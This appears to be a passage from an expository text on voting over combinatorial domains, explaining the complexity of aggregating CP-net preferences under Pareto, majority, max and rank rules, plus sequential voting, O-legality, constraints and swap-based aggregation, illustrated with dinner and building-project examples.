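The results hold when all features are binary, every network is acyclic, every agent ranks every feature, and the networks are polynomially connected. In polynomially connected networks, the number of directed paths between any two features grows no faster than a power of the network's size. Lukasiewicz and Malizia do not require the profile to be O-legal.

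Limiting the number of paths keeps the chains of flips short. An agent can improve the same binary feature twice only if one of its parents flips in between, because a different row of the table has to apply. So a feature flips at most one more time than its parents do in total. Tracing this back through the graph shows that a feature flips at most as many times as there are paths ending at it, counting the feature itself as one path. Without this limit, even a small network can have a great many paths. If each of twenty features has the two before it as parents, 6,765 paths lead from the first feature to the last.

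The columns for max and rank come from the 2022 companion paper by Lukasiewicz and Malizia.

| Task | Pareto | Majority | Max | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: does x beat y? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Θ₂-complete | P-complete |
| Is x optimal? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂-complete | P-complete |
| Does an optimal outcome exist? | always | Σ₂-complete | Σ₃-complete | always |
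| Is x the optimum? | very easy (LOGSPACE) | Π₂-complete | Π₂-complete | P-complete |
| Does an optimum exist? | P-complete | Π₂-hard, in D₂ | Π₂-hard, in Σ₃ | P-complete |

The hardness results also hold for partial networks and for features with more than two values, since these settings include the simpler one as a special case.

### Why the rules differ

Pareto dominance is in NP because one chain per agent is enough to prove that everyone prefers x to y. The problem is already NP-complete for a single agent, where it is the ordinary comparison of two outcomes.

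The other Pareto tasks are easier than one might expect, because a single dissenter is enough to disprove unanimity. Since the Pareto optimum has to be everyone's favourite, the host can test an outcome by checking the guests one by one and rejecting it as soon as she finds one who could improve it with one flip. This test is in LOGSPACE, meaning that it takes hardly any memory beyond what she needs to keep her place in the tables. To check whether an optimum exists, she runs the forward sweep on each network and compares the favourites.

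Finding a Pareto-optimal outcome is also easy, since any guest's favourite will do. It is difficult to check whether a compromise that is nobody's favourite is Pareto-optimal, because there may be an outcome among a million that everyone likes better.

Under the majority rule, one agent's disagreement is not enough to show that an outcome isn't best. To show that mw is not majority optimal, the host can name mr and point to two flips, since both Alice and Carol improve mw by switching to red wine. To show that mr is not the majority optimum, she can name fw and show that mr fails to beat it. Bob's chain mr → mw → fw proves that he prefers fw. For Carol, the host must show that no chain leads from fw to mr. This is quick to check with four dinners, but with dozens of features there may be no short proof. Refuting a majority optimum therefore involves both finding a rival and checking that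 some agents have no chain from it to the proposed optimum. This is why recognising a majority optimum is Π₂-complete, while recognising a majority-optimal outcome is only co-NP-complete.

These problems are hard even for very small groups. *Pareto and Majority Voting in mCP-nets*, a shorter account of the same results by Lukasiewicz and Malizia, shows that two agents are enough to make it hard to recognise a Pareto-optimal outcome, three to make it hard to recognise a majority-optimal one, and six to make it hard to tell whether a majority-optimal outcome exists.

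The figure of three is the lowest possible. Two agents form a majority only if they agree, so for them the majority rule is the same as the Pareto rule, and recognising an optimum is very easy. Adding a third agent moves this question from one of the lowest complexity classes to the second level of the hierarchy. The figure of six, for deciding whether an optimum exists, may not be the lowest possible. Two agents always have a majority-optimal outcome, but the theorem doesn't cover three, four or five agents.

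Max voting is harder still because it needs exact counts. A list of chains can prove that at least 40 agents prefer x to y, but to show that x wins under the max rule, we must also know that fewer agents prefer y. A computer can find the exact number of supporters by using the imaginary helper to answer a series of questions. The first is whether at least half the agents prefer x. Depending on the answer, the next is whether at least a quarter or at least three quarters do, and so on. For 1,000 agents this takes about ten questions, and another ten give the number of opponents. The remaining agents must be undecided. This method puts max dominance in Θ₂.

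If the number of agents is fixed, a fixed number of questions is enough to decide max dominance, so the problem is Θ₂-complete only when the number of agents is unlimited. Recognising a max-optimal outcome is Π₂-complete even for four agents. Four is again the smallest number for which this holds, because max and majority are the same for up to three agents.

The exact counts also explain why recognising an optimum is no harder than recognising an optimal outcome under max. Once the computer has the counts, showing that x beats y takes as much work as showing that it doesn't. Deciding whether a max-optimal outcome exists also requires searching for a candidate, which raises the problem to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Malizia (2018) first proved this existence problem Σ₃-complete in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets*. The later proof needs only eight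 agents.

If every agent's network is a tree, a computer can compare two outcomes quickly, which removes one layer of search from some problems. Recognising a majority optimum then falls from Π₂ to co-NP, and deciding whether a max-optimal outcome exists falls from the third level of the polynomial hierarchy to the second. Deciding whether a majority-optimal outcome exists may still be hard. Trees do not reduce the complexity of the general method for this problem, because both of its searches run over outcomes, one for a candidate and one for a rival that beats it.

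### Turning a formula into two networks

The proof that Pareto optimality is hard to recognise turns a logical formula into a pair of agents. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or y)" has two variables and two clauses. It is satisfiable because both clauses are true when both variables are true. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete if clauses can have three entries, so deciding whether it is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete.

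Lukasiewicz and Malizia start by building a network for one agent. All its features have the values 0 and 1.

| Feature | The agent prefers 1 to 0 when |
|---|---|
| x-true and x-false, and a similar pair for every other variable | always |
| one for each entry "x" in a clause | x-true is 1 and x-false is 0 |
| one for each entry "not-x" in a clause | x-true is 0 and x-false is 1 |
| one for each clause | at least one of the clause's entries is 1 |

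In all other cases she prefers 0. In the starting outcome, every feature is 0. In the target outcome, the variable and clause features are 1 and the entry features are 0. The agent prefers the target to the start if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

In the example, a chain of ten flips leads to the target. The agent first changes x-true and y-true to 1, which corresponds to making both variables true. She can then improve the two entries for y, one in each clause, and after that the two clauses. Next she changes x-false and y-false to 1. Now no entry meets its condition, so she prefers 0 for the entries and changes both back. She would also prefer to change the clauses back, but she doesn't have to, so the chain can end at the target.

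If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such chain exists. The agent never wants to change x-true or x-false back to 0, so whichever she changes first determines the truth value of x for the entire chain. If she changes x-true first, no entry for not-x can ever become 1. The clauses that become 1 in a chain must therefore all be true under a single assignment of truth values. For the formula "x and not-x", one of the two clauses always stays at 0.

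This network alone shows that comparing two outcomes is NP-hard. To extend the construction to Pareto optimality, Lukasiewicz and Malizia use two copies of all the features, a left copy and a right copy, and add some linking features. The first agent's preferences over the left copy are as described above. Her linking features form an upside-down pyramid on top of its clauses. Each linking feature has two or three parents in the previous layer, and she prefers 1 for it only if all its parents are 1. The tip of the pyramid can therefore become 1 only after every clause in the left copy has become 1. A single feature with all the clauses as parents would have the same effect, but its table would be exponentially large.

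The tip is a parent of all the variable features in the right copy, and the first agent prefers 1 for those features only if the tip is 1. The second agent has the same network with the two copies exchanged, so for her this restriction applies to the left copy instead of the right.

If the formula is satisfiable, the first agent can bring the left copy to its target, then set all the linking features to 1, and finally bring the right copy to its target. The second agent can reach the same outcome by starting on the right. Both agents prefer this outcome to the starting outcome, so the starting outcome is not Pareto optimal.

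If the formula is unsatisfiable, the first agent can never open the lock. In every outcome she prefers to the start, the right copy is still entirely 0, and at least one variable feature in the left copy is 1, because her first flip must set one to 1 and she cannot undo it. But in every outcome the second agent prefers to the start, the left copy is entirely 0. No outcome is therefore better than the start for both agents, so the start is Pareto optimal.

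The start is thus Pareto optimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The construction is also small. For example, a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has 2^100 possible truth assignments but gives fewer than 4,000 features, each with at most three parents. A fast test for Pareto optimality would therefore give a fast test for unsatisfiability.

One agent's dependencies run from left to right and the other's from right to left, as with Alice and Bob. The profile is not O-legal, so this proof does not show whether the task is equally hard for groups whose members can all decide on the features in the same order.

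Real guests are unlikely to have preferences like these. Small problems are manageable in any case, since with ten binary features a computer can compare all 1,024 outcomes. For larger problems, researchers have used SAT solvers, programs that decide satisfiability quickly in many practical cases. SAT solvers are best suited to the first level of the hierarchy, because a question on the second level can require solving one formula after another.

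### Why rank is easy

In their 2004 table, Rossi and colleagues rated every task under the rank rule as difficult. Their algorithm found ranks by going through every outcome, which takes exponential time. Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that every rank task takes only polynomial time, because an outcome's rank is the number of features on which it differs from the agent's favourite. Finding the favourites of 1,000 agents over twenty features takes 20,000 table look-ups, and the rest is counting. A rank optimum exists exactly if, on every feature, one value is the most common among the agents' favourites, so only ties can prevent it.

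The rule is fast because it ignores everything except the favourites. That also causes its poor results, so its speed is a weak argument for using it.

The rank tasks are nevertheless P-complete, which probably limits how much parallel computers can help. Malizia showed this with Boolean circuits, which combine simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. He turned each gate into a feature whose parents are the gates that feed into it. In each row of the feature's table, the preferred value is the gate's output for those inputs, so the forward sweep computes the output of every gate. Evaluating circuits is a standard example of a task that computers have to do largely in sequence.

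This seems a minor problem for groups, because different agents' sweeps don't depend on each other and can run at the same time. The computer has to wait only when there are long chains of dependencies within one network. The result also explains why, in the Pareto column, checking that a given outcome is everyone's favourite is easier than finding out whether the agents share a favourite. The computer can check all the features of a given outcome at once, but it has to work out the features of a favourite in order.

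### The remaining gaps

Lukasiewicz and Malizia did not determine the exact complexity class of two tasks. One is deciding whether a majority optimum exists. An optimum beats every other outcome, so it is also the only optimal outcome. An optimum therefore exists exactly when there is an optimal outcome and every optimal outcome is an optimum. Checking the first condition is a Σ₂ problem and checking the second is a Π₂ problem, so the task is in D₂, but they proved only Π₂-hardness.

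A standard argument about tournaments closes this gap. Suppose there are n binary features and no majority optimum. Two outcomes can never each beat the other, so in any set of outcomes there is one that at least half of the others fail to beat. We move this outcome to a list and remove from the set all those that fail to beat it. Each round removes at least half of the set, so after n rounds at most one outcome is left. If one is left, it isn't an optimum, so we can add to the list an outcome that it fails to beat. The list now has at most n + 1 entries, and every outcome fails to beat some other outcome on it.

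If there is an optimum, it beats everything else on any list, so no such list can exist. A majority optimum therefore exists exactly if, for every list of n + 1 outcomes (21 for twenty features), there is an outcome that beats all the others on the list. The chains of the winning majorities are short enough to check, so the question is in Π₂, and the hardness proof makes it Π₂-complete.

The other gap concerns deciding whether a max optimum exists. The same argument applies, but the result is weaker because checking a victory under max is harder. It shows that the problem is in both Σ₃ and Π₃, the counterpart of Σ₃ with the reverse pattern. The problem is therefore probably easier than deciding whether a max-optimal outcome exists, which is Σ₃-complete. Its exact class still seems to be open.

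A third open question is whether the results need the assumption of polynomial connectedness. They would not need it if Allen and colleagues are right in conjecturing that an acyclic network with n binary features never requires a chain of more than (n + 1)²/4 flips. Boutilier and colleagues had already found tree-shaped networks that reach this number. Their trees have n = 2k + 1 features and two outcomes that only one chain connects, with k² + 2k + 1 = (n + 1)²/4 flips. For five features, the chain has nine flips.

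When each of twenty features has the two before it as parents, the bound from counting paths is thousands of flips, while the conjectured bound is only 110. A weaker result would be enough for the complexity table, since any bound polynomial in n would put dominance in NP for all acyclic binary networks. No one seems to have proved or disproved the conjecture yet.

### When agents leave their tables incomplete

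Haret and colleagues studied the same rules for generalised CP-nets, in which agents state only the preferences they wish to. In their example, Alice is looking for a place to stay in New York and prefers Queens to Brooklyn and Brooklyn to Manhattan. If the price is normal and the apartment is not in Manhattan, she would rather share it than have it to herself. She says nothing about other cases.

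With this freedom, agents can easily contradict themselves. When Alice adds that she prefers Manhattan to Queens if the price is high, her preferences among expensive apartments form a cycle. Even an acyclic graph no longer guarantees consistency. A diner might prefer red wine to white if there is a starter, white to rosé if there is cheese, and rosé to red if there is dessert. Her graph is acyclic because every arrow points to the wine, but her preferences form a cycle at a dinner with all three courses. Haret and colleagues proved that checking an acyclic generalised network for such cycles is co-NP-complete.

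Nine tasks were examined under the Pareto, majority, max and rank rules. Under Pareto, all nine are PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as anything in the polynomial hierarchy. Most of the differences in complexity between Pareto, majority and max disappear, because comparing two outcomes is already PSPACE-complete for a single agent. A computer can go through the agents and outcomes one at a time and reuse the same memory, so adding layers of search doesn't move the tasks into a harder class. Rank loses its advantage too, since ranks based on longest chains are PSPACE-hard to compare.

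Adding agents does make it harder to test for undominated outcomes. For a single agent, checking that an outcome is undominated is in P, because it only requires looking for one improving flip. For two agents under the Pareto rule, it is PSPACE-complete, because an outcome that both prefer may be many flips away. The complexity of deciding whether any undominated outcome exists rises from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

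The proof for two agents uses an inconsistent second agent, whose single statement implies only that one particular outcome is better than itself. That outcome is then dominated for the pair exactly when it is also better than itself for the first agent, and checking this is PSPACE-complete. Haret and colleagues allow inconsistent agents on purpose and leave open whether the tasks would be easier if everyone were consistent, so we can conclude little from the result about groups of consistent people. But a host could not easily make sure that her group is consistent, because checking even one generalised network for consistency is PSPACE-complete in general.

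## Can the group decide one feature at a time?

Most of the computation in global voting goes into comparing complete outcomes. The host can avoid these comparisons by holding a separate vote on each feature, so her guests choose only between meat and fish or between red and white wine. Referendums with several questions already work like this. The quality of the result depends largely on what the voters know about the other features when they vote.

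### Voting on every feature at once

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each write down a favourite dinner without knowing how the others will vote. If the host counts the dishes and the wines separately, the winner is fr, as with rank voting. An outcome that loses every pairwise vote, as fr does, is called a Condorcet loser.

*The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) describes a related effect. In a version used in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024), 13 people vote on three proposals. Three support only the first proposal, three only the second and three only the third. One person supports all three, and each of the remaining three supports a different pair. Every proposal fails by 7 votes to 6, so the group rejects all three, the only combination that nobody voted for.

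This happened in California in 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that not one matched the county's result on all 28. They note that this is unsurprising, because 28 propositions have more than 268 million possible combinations of answers. The votes on three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are stronger evidence. The county approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen, while 26 percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

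Ballots like these record only favourites, so a combination that nobody chose may be a good compromise, but the winning combination may also be the one most voters like least. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) gives an example in which five voters decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool and two want only the court. These four rank the other facility alone second, neither facility third and both last. The fifth voter wants both. If everyone votes for their favourite, each facility passes by 3 to 2, and the town builds both, which is the worst outcome for four of the five voters.

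Deciding one feature at a time can go wrong when voters' preferences are not separable. A voter's preferences are separable if her preferred value for each feature never depends on the other features, so that her CP-net has no arrows. According to Lacy and Niou, in *A problem with referendums* (2000), simultaneous votes on the features can even elect an outcome that every voter ranks last when preferences are nonseparable.

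Separable rankings are rare among all possible rankings. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams and colleagues count 8 out of 24 for two yes-or-no propositions, but only 384 out of 40,320 for three. People don't pick their rankings at random, so we can't infer from these shares how common separable preferences are in practice. But dependencies are easy to find. For example, a voter may support longer prison sentences only if the state also builds more prisons.

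### Announcing each result before the next vote

Sequential voting lets agents take earlier results into account. It works as follows:

1. The organiser puts the features in an order.
2. Each agent ranks the values of the first feature, and a voting rule selects one of them.
3. The organiser announces the selected value.
4. For the next feature, each agent finds the row of its table that matches the values announced so far, and votes by that row. The group repeats this until every feature has a value.

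The rule for a single feature is called a local rule. For binary features, majority voting is the obvious choice. With more values, the winner can depend on the rule. In an example from Lang and Xia, eight voters choose among three values, say main dishes A, B and C. Three voters rank them A ≻ B ≻ C, two B ≻ C ≻ A, one C ≻ A ≻ B and two C ≻ B ≻ A. If only first choices count, A and C tie with three votes each and B comes last. The Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, selects B with 9 points, against 8 for C and 7 for A. The local rule for the main dish therefore also determines which rows the voters use for the wine.

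Step 4 requires every agent to have a matching row, and whether they all do depends on the order of the features. A profile is O-legal if, in the order O, every agent's preference over each feature depends only on earlier features. The organiser can look for such an order by drawing all the agents' arrows in one graph. If the graph has no cycle, any order that places parents before children works. The agents' networks don't need to have the same arrows.

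If the group decides the features in a suitable order, each agent already knows the values of all the features that affect its current vote, so it never has to guess them. *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* (Xia, Lang and Ying, 2007) calls such a procedure epistemically safe.

Suppose Bob cancels and Dan takes his place. Dan had the same tables as Alice in the earlier example about the max rule, but now he prefers fish to meat and white wine to red, regardless of the rest of the meal. The only arrow in the three networks is Alice's, from Main to Wine, so the profile is O-legal with Main first.

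| Vote | Alice | Carol | Dan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | m | f | f | fish, 2 to 1 |
| Wine, given fish | w | r | w | white, 2 to 1 |

The group chooses fw. Alice lost the first vote, but she could then use her row for fish and help white wine win. If the host had asked about the wine first, Alice would have had to guess whether fish would win. Going by her favourite dinner, she would have voted for red, which would have won by 2 to 1. Fish would still have won, giving fr, although she and Dan both prefer fw.

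Carol's tables don't rank fw and mr, but the host doesn't need to know which she prefers, because sequential voting gives fw either way. If she prefers fw, it beats every other dinner. If she prefers mr, the majorities form a cycle in which mr beats fw, fw beats fr and fr beats mr. Lang and Xia prove that the agents' CP-nets always contain enough information to find the sequential winner, and that every suitable order of the features produces the same one.

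O-legality is a much weaker requirement than separability. With two binary features, 12 of the 24 rankings are legal for the order with Main first, and 8 of these are separable. For two main dishes and k wines, there are (k + 1)!/2^k times as many legal rankings as separable ones, which is nearly 39,000 times as many for ten wines. Legal rankings are still a tiny share of all rankings when there are many features. Assuming O-legality seems most reasonable when the decision has a natural order, as with a meal, or an election in which voters want to know who will be president before they choose a vice-president.

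### When no order suits everyone

The profile of Alice, Bob and Carol is not O-legal. The host can still hold the votes in sequence, but someone has to vote on a feature without knowing the value of one of its parents. Lang and Xia cite experiments by Plott and Levine in which people tended to be optimistic, voting for the value in their favourite outcome.

If the host asks about the main dish first, Bob optimistically votes for fish, which wins with his vote and Carol's. Alice and Bob then choose white wine, and the result is fw. If the host asks about the wine first, Alice optimistically votes for red, which wins with her vote and Carol's. Alice and Bob both want meat with red wine, so the result is mr. The host can therefore give Bob his favourite dinner or Alice hers by choosing which question to ask first.

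Both results are better than fr, the outcome of simultaneous voting. Lacy and Niou showed that sequential majority voting on binary features never elects a Condorcet loser, whatever order the features are voted on. Endriss gives a short proof. At the last vote, only two outcomes are left and the voters know what they are, so the winner beats at least one other outcome.

This is a weak guarantee when there are many features, because voters know all the other decisions only at the last vote. Lang and Xia illustrate this with three projects, A, B and C, and an odd number of voters, say 101. Fifty voters most want A and B without C, and rank building all three last. Another fifty most want A and C without B, and rank building all three second to last, above only A and B without C. The last voter prefers every outcome without A to every outcome with it, but if A is built she wants B and C as well.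 Optimistic voting approves A by 100 to 1, then B by 51 to 50, then C by 51 to 50. The town builds all three projects, although every voter would prefer any of the four outcomes without A.

In *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, Conitzer, Lang and Xia address the worry that the chair could control the result by choosing the order in which features are decided. They assume that the chair knows how everyone would vote at every stage, so each agent's tables need extra rows for parents whose values are still open, such as "wine undecided: fish" for Bob. They prove that deciding whether some order makes a given outcome win is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether some order makes it lose. They count this difficulty in favour of sequential voting.

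This protection seems weak, because six features have only 720 orders and a computer can try them all. A better safeguard is to use a suitable order whenever there is one. All suitable orders give the same winner, so a chair who wanted a different result would have to insist on an order that left some voters guessing, and the voters would probably notice.

### What the sequential rule inherits

Lang and Xia also examined which properties of the local rules carry over to the sequential rule when the profile is O-legal. They assume each agent has a complete ranking of the outcomes, even if the vote uses only the tables.

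| Property | Requirement | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging two agents' votes changes nothing | yes |
| Consistency | If two separate groups choose the same outcome, they also choose it together | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | An outcome that beats every other by majority wins | yes |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the outcomes relabels the winner in the same way | no |
| Participation | No agent gets a better result by staying away | no |
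| Efficiency | No other outcome is better for everyone | no |

Condorcet consistency carries over because a Condorcet winner beats every other outcome, including those that differ from it in only one feature. In an O-legal profile, an agent's preference between two outcomes that differ this way matches her vote on that feature, given the values of the earlier features. So each value of the Condorcet winner wins the vote on its feature.

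The converse is false, since a sequential winner can lose to another outcome by a large majority. Lang and Xia give an example that can be retold as a dinner for five. Two guests want fish and red wine and care more about the wine. Two others want meat and white wine and care more about the main dish. The fifth wants fish and white wine. Fish and white wine each win by 3 to 2, but four of the five would prefer meat with red wine, because it gives them their choice on the feature they care about more.

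This cannot happen if everyone cares most about the features that come first, meaning that each agent compares any two outcomes by the first feature on which the outcomes differ. Lang and Xia show that the sequential majority winner is then always a Condorcet winner. But CP-nets do not record which features matter most, so the host cannot check this condition from the tables.

Participation can fail because a vote that gets a voter what she wants on one feature may change what the others want on the next. Suppose the main dish can be fish, meat or pasta, and the local rule gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and none for a third. Two guests rank fish first, meat second and pasta last, and they want white wine with fish but red with anything else. On their own, they choose fish with white wine. A third guest ranks meat first, pasta second and fish last. She wants white wine with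 everything, and cares more about the wine than about the food. If she votes, meat gets 7 points and fish gets 6. The other two then outvote her on the wine, and the result is meat with red. She prefers fish with white, which the group would have chosen without her vote.

Efficiency is the most serious loss. Sequential voting avoids the bad outcome that rank voting produced with the pool, the library and the car park. The pool and the library each pass by 2 to 1, and then all three neighbours reject the car park, because they wanted it only if one of the other projects failed. But announcing results does not help when preferences are separable. Suppose each neighbour wants a different two of the projects and dislikes the third so much that she would rather build nothing than all three. Every project then passes by 2 to 1, whatever the order of the votes, even though all three neighbours would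 rather build nothing.

With two binary features and an odd number of agents, majority voting on each feature never selects an outcome that every agent likes less than another. The majorities for the two winning values share at least one agent, who prefers the winning outcome to its opposite. Lang and Xia cite a theorem by Benoit and Kornhauser for larger cases with separable preferences. If there are at least three features, or two features of which one has at least three values, feature-by-feature voting is efficient in this sense only if it is a dictatorship, whatever local rules are used.

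The neighbours' vote also violates neutrality. Xia and colleagues prove that if a sequential rule on binary features is either efficient or neutral, its winner is always some voter's favourite. The neighbours' vote selected all three projects, which was nobody's favourite outcome. Sequential majority voting is neutral when there are only two binary features.

Lang and Xia found that whether the sequential rule is monotonic depends only on the local rule for the last feature. Changing an agent's order for an earlier feature would change how the agent compares several separate pairs of outcomes, and some of those pairs would not include the winner. Raising the winner alone can therefore affect only the votes on the last feature. In a stronger version of monotonicity, agents may raise several outcomes at once, and the sequential rule satisfies this version if and only if all its local rules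 do.

In the examples of lost participation and efficiency, the agents' complaints rest on comparisons that their CP-nets leave open. For instance, a neighbour's tables don't imply that she prefers building none of the three projects to building all of them. But if we count only preferences that the networks imply, then in an O-legal profile with binary features, no outcome beats the sequential majority winner under the majority rule for whole outcomes.

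To see why, let x be the winner and y another outcome, and take an agent whose network ranks y above x. A chain of improving flips leads from x to y. Of the features that flip, take the one earliest in the voting order. Its parents never flip, so the same row applies throughout, and the feature ends on a value that the agent prefers to the one in x. It is therefore the first feature on which x and y differ, and the agent voted for y's value when the group chose x's. At most half the agents can have done this, but y needs more than half to beat x.

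So an O-legal profile of this kind always has a majority-optimal outcome, and the host can find one quickly. Without O-legality, just deciding whether one exists is Σ₂-complete. The guarantee depends partly on the majority rule, which counts undecided agents against any change. Xia and colleagues show that with p binary features, the winner is guaranteed to beat or tie with p other outcomes, but sometimes no more than that. For twenty features, this is 20 outcomes out of more than a million.

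### Communication and computing costs

In a sequential vote on twenty binary features, each agent answers twenty questions. Ranking every outcome takes far more information. Endriss notes that six binary features allow 64! different rankings, about 10^89. Voting for a single complete outcome takes little effort but reveals too little about the agents' preferences. If 20 people choose at random among the 1,024 outcomes of ten binary features, there is about an 83 percent chance that no outcome gets more than one vote, in which case the tie-breaking rule picks the winner.

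Sequential voting needs as little computation as rank voting, with one table look-up per agent and feature. It looks up the rows that match what the group has decided, whereas rank voting looks up the rows that lead to each agent's own favourite.

Sequential voting takes longer if people have to go to the polls for each round. Features that don't depend on each other can share a round, so the number of rounds is the number of features in the longest chain of arrows. If the agents hand over their CP-nets at the start, a computer can run all the rounds without asking them anything more.

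When arrows form a cycle, the organiser can group the features in it into a cluster and treat the cluster as one large feature. Alice, Bob and Carol would then vote on the four complete dinners. Xia and colleagues measure how much work this takes by adding up the number of joint values in each cluster. Twenty binary features in ten pairs have 40 joint values in total, but a single cluster of all twenty has more than a million. Other rules, designed for profiles that are not O-legal, need no clusters.

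### Forbidden combinations

Sometimes the winning outcome is not available. Alice, Carol and Dan chose fish with white wine, but the kitchen may not be able to serve that combination. *Aggregating CP-nets with unfeasible outcomes* (Grandi, Luo and colleagues, 2014) looks for ways to ensure that a group with an O-legal profile chooses a feasible outcome.

They first identify cases in which ordinary sequential majority voting is enough. In one case, all features are binary, all preferences are separable, every agent's favourite is feasible and each constraint involves only two features. Suppose a constraint forbids a together with b, but a majority vote among an odd number of agents selects both. Then more than half of the favourites include a and more than half include b, so at least one includes both, contradicting the assumption that every favourite is feasible. The argument fails for constraints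 on three features. If the town can afford any two of the pool, the library and the car park, but not all three, each neighbour's favourite pair is affordable, but the vote still approves all three.

Agents with conditional preferences need to meet two stricter conditions. Each agent's network must have an arrow between any two features linked by a constraint. And no row of a preference table may rank first a value that, combined with the parents' values, leaves no feasible outcome. If both conditions hold, the features are binary and each constraint involves only two features, nobody votes for a value that would lead to an infeasible outcome. These conditions are demanding, since agents may not know the constraints.

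For all other cases, Grandi and colleagues propose a modified procedure called CLA. Before each vote, it removes every value of the current feature that can't be part of a feasible outcome given the decisions so far. The agents then vote on the remaining values using their usual tables. If the kitchen can't serve fish with white wine, both main dishes are still possible, because fish can come with red. Fish wins 2 to 1. CLA then removes white wine, so the group gets fr.

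The removal step has to consider constraints that act through other features. Suppose the menu pairs fish only with white wine and white wine only with cheese, and the kitchen has run out of cheese. CLA starts from the feature furthest from the main course. It removes white wine because there is no cheese, then removes fish because there is no white wine, so the guests know before the first vote that they will have meat.

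One such sweep removes exactly the values that cannot lead to a feasible outcome if the constraints form a tree, meaning that each links two features and the links contain no loops. CLA then always returns a feasible outcome if one exists. With m features of at most d values each, a sweep takes on the order of m·d² steps, and CLA needs one sweep per feature. For twenty binary features, this is about 1,600 steps plus the votes. A more elaborate version handles constraints that are close to a tree. With other constraints, the sweep may leave a value that leads to a dead end, and the procedure then has to go back and change earlier decisions. This can take very long, because even finding a feasible outcome is NP-hard in general.

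Like ordinary sequential voting, CLA inherits anonymity and consistency from its local rules but can lose neutrality, participation and efficiency. Grandi and colleagues show that, for a single agent, CLA returns a feasible outcome that no other feasible outcome dominates. The argument about chains of flips extends this result to groups with binary features. Suppose a feasible outcome y first differs from the winner on some feature. Then y's value for that feature was still available when the group voted on it, and it lost. So no feasible outcome beats the winner under the majority rule.

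A ban can still bring back the guessing that O-legality was supposed to prevent. Dan's preferences are separable, so he votes for fish without hesitation. But if the ban rules out white wine with fish, that vote also commits him to red. If he cares more about the wine than about the main dish, he would prefer meat with white, but under CLA he never gets to weigh one against the other.

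## What if the agents' dependencies run in opposite directions?

Sequential voting works best when one order of the features suits every agent, but even small groups often have no such order. If three guests rank the four dinners at random, one order suits all of them only about 21 percent of the time. With ten guests, this falls to 0.2 percent.

With more features, even a single agent's ranking is unlikely to fit any order of the features. *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2008) proves that for n binary features, at most a share n!/2^(2^(n−2)) of all rankings fits an acyclic network. The same bound follows from a short count. For any given order, fixing the values of all but the last two features leaves four outcomes, and half of their 24 possible rankings are legal for those two features. A legal ranking must meet this condition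 for each of the 2^(n−2) ways of fixing the other values, so a random ranking is legal for that order with a probability of at most 1/2^(2^(n−2)). Multiplying by the n! possible orders gives the bound, which is about 1 percent for six features and about 3 × 10^−71 for ten.

Real preferences are not random, but a single agent whose dependencies don't fit an order of the features is enough to rule that order out for the group. Allowing cyclic networks avoids the problem, because every ranking then fits some network. We can make each feature depend on all the others and fill in the rows of its preference table from the ranking, although the tables may then be very large.

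### Voting on every swap

Xia and colleagues' method, hypercubewise aggregation, accepts any networks, cyclic or not. With n binary features, the outcomes are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each edge is a swap between two outcomes that differ in one feature. The group votes on every swap, with each agent following the matching row of its preference table. An arrow then points from the losing outcome to the winning one, like an improving flip for the group. A rule selects the overall winners from this graph.

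A swap fixes the values of all the other features, so nobody has to guess them. There is also no need to search for chains of flips. Twenty features have about 10.5 million swaps, which is a lot, but far fewer than the 550 billion pairs of outcomes.

In the earlier table of votes on the four swaps, mr and fw each beat both mw and fr by 2 to 1. Both are therefore local Condorcet winners, meaning that a majority prefers each to every dinner that differs from it in one feature. None of the swap votes compares mr with fw, the one pair that Carol's tables don't rank.

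These majorities form a CP-net. The group prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and it prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Main and Wine now depend on each other, although each guest's network is acyclic. Alice always wants meat and Carol always wants fish, so their votes on the main dish cancel out and Bob's preference table determines the majority. Bob's and Carol's votes on the wine also cancel out, so Alice's table determines that majority. The group's network is the same as that of the diner in the introduction who only wants the wine to match the food.

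A vote can also produce the inconsistent preferences of the other cyclic diner from the introduction. In the earlier four-agent example of a majority cycle, each of the four majority comparisons is a swap. Majorities prefer mr to mw, mw to fw, fw to fr and fr to mr, so no dinner is a local Condorcet winner.

### Local, global and real winners

A global Condorcet winner is an outcome that you can reach from every other outcome by following a chain of arrows, with no chain leading away from it. There is at most one, and it is always also a local winner. The three guests have none, because no chain connects mr and fw. With a suitable order of the features and an odd number of agents, sequential voting selects the global winner of binary majority votes.

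Despite its name, a global Condorcet winner need not win a vote between complete outcomes, because different majorities can support different steps of a chain. For example, Alice, Carol and Dan chose fw in their sequential vote, and the chain mr → fr → fw leads to it. Carol and Dan support the first step, and Alice and Dan support the second, but only Dan's network ranks fw above mr. *Majority-rule-based preference aggregation on multi-attribute domains with CP-nets* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2011) gives an example without a suitable order in which a global winner even loses a majority vote to another outcome.

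Local winners can do worse still. An example from Xia and colleagues works as a story about three neighbours and their building projects:

| Neighbour | Wants in any case | Other preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pool | library exactly if there is a pool; car park exactly if there is a library |
| 2 | library | car park exactly if there is a library; pool exactly if there is a car park |
| 3 | car park | pool exactly if there is a car park; library exactly if there is a pool |

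All three neighbours most want to build all three projects. But if nothing has been built yet, each project on its own has only one supporter, so building nothing is also a local Condorcet winner. The swap votes can't show that everyone would rather build all three, because each vote is on changing a single feature.

Xia and colleagues consider three standard rules for selecting winners from the graph:

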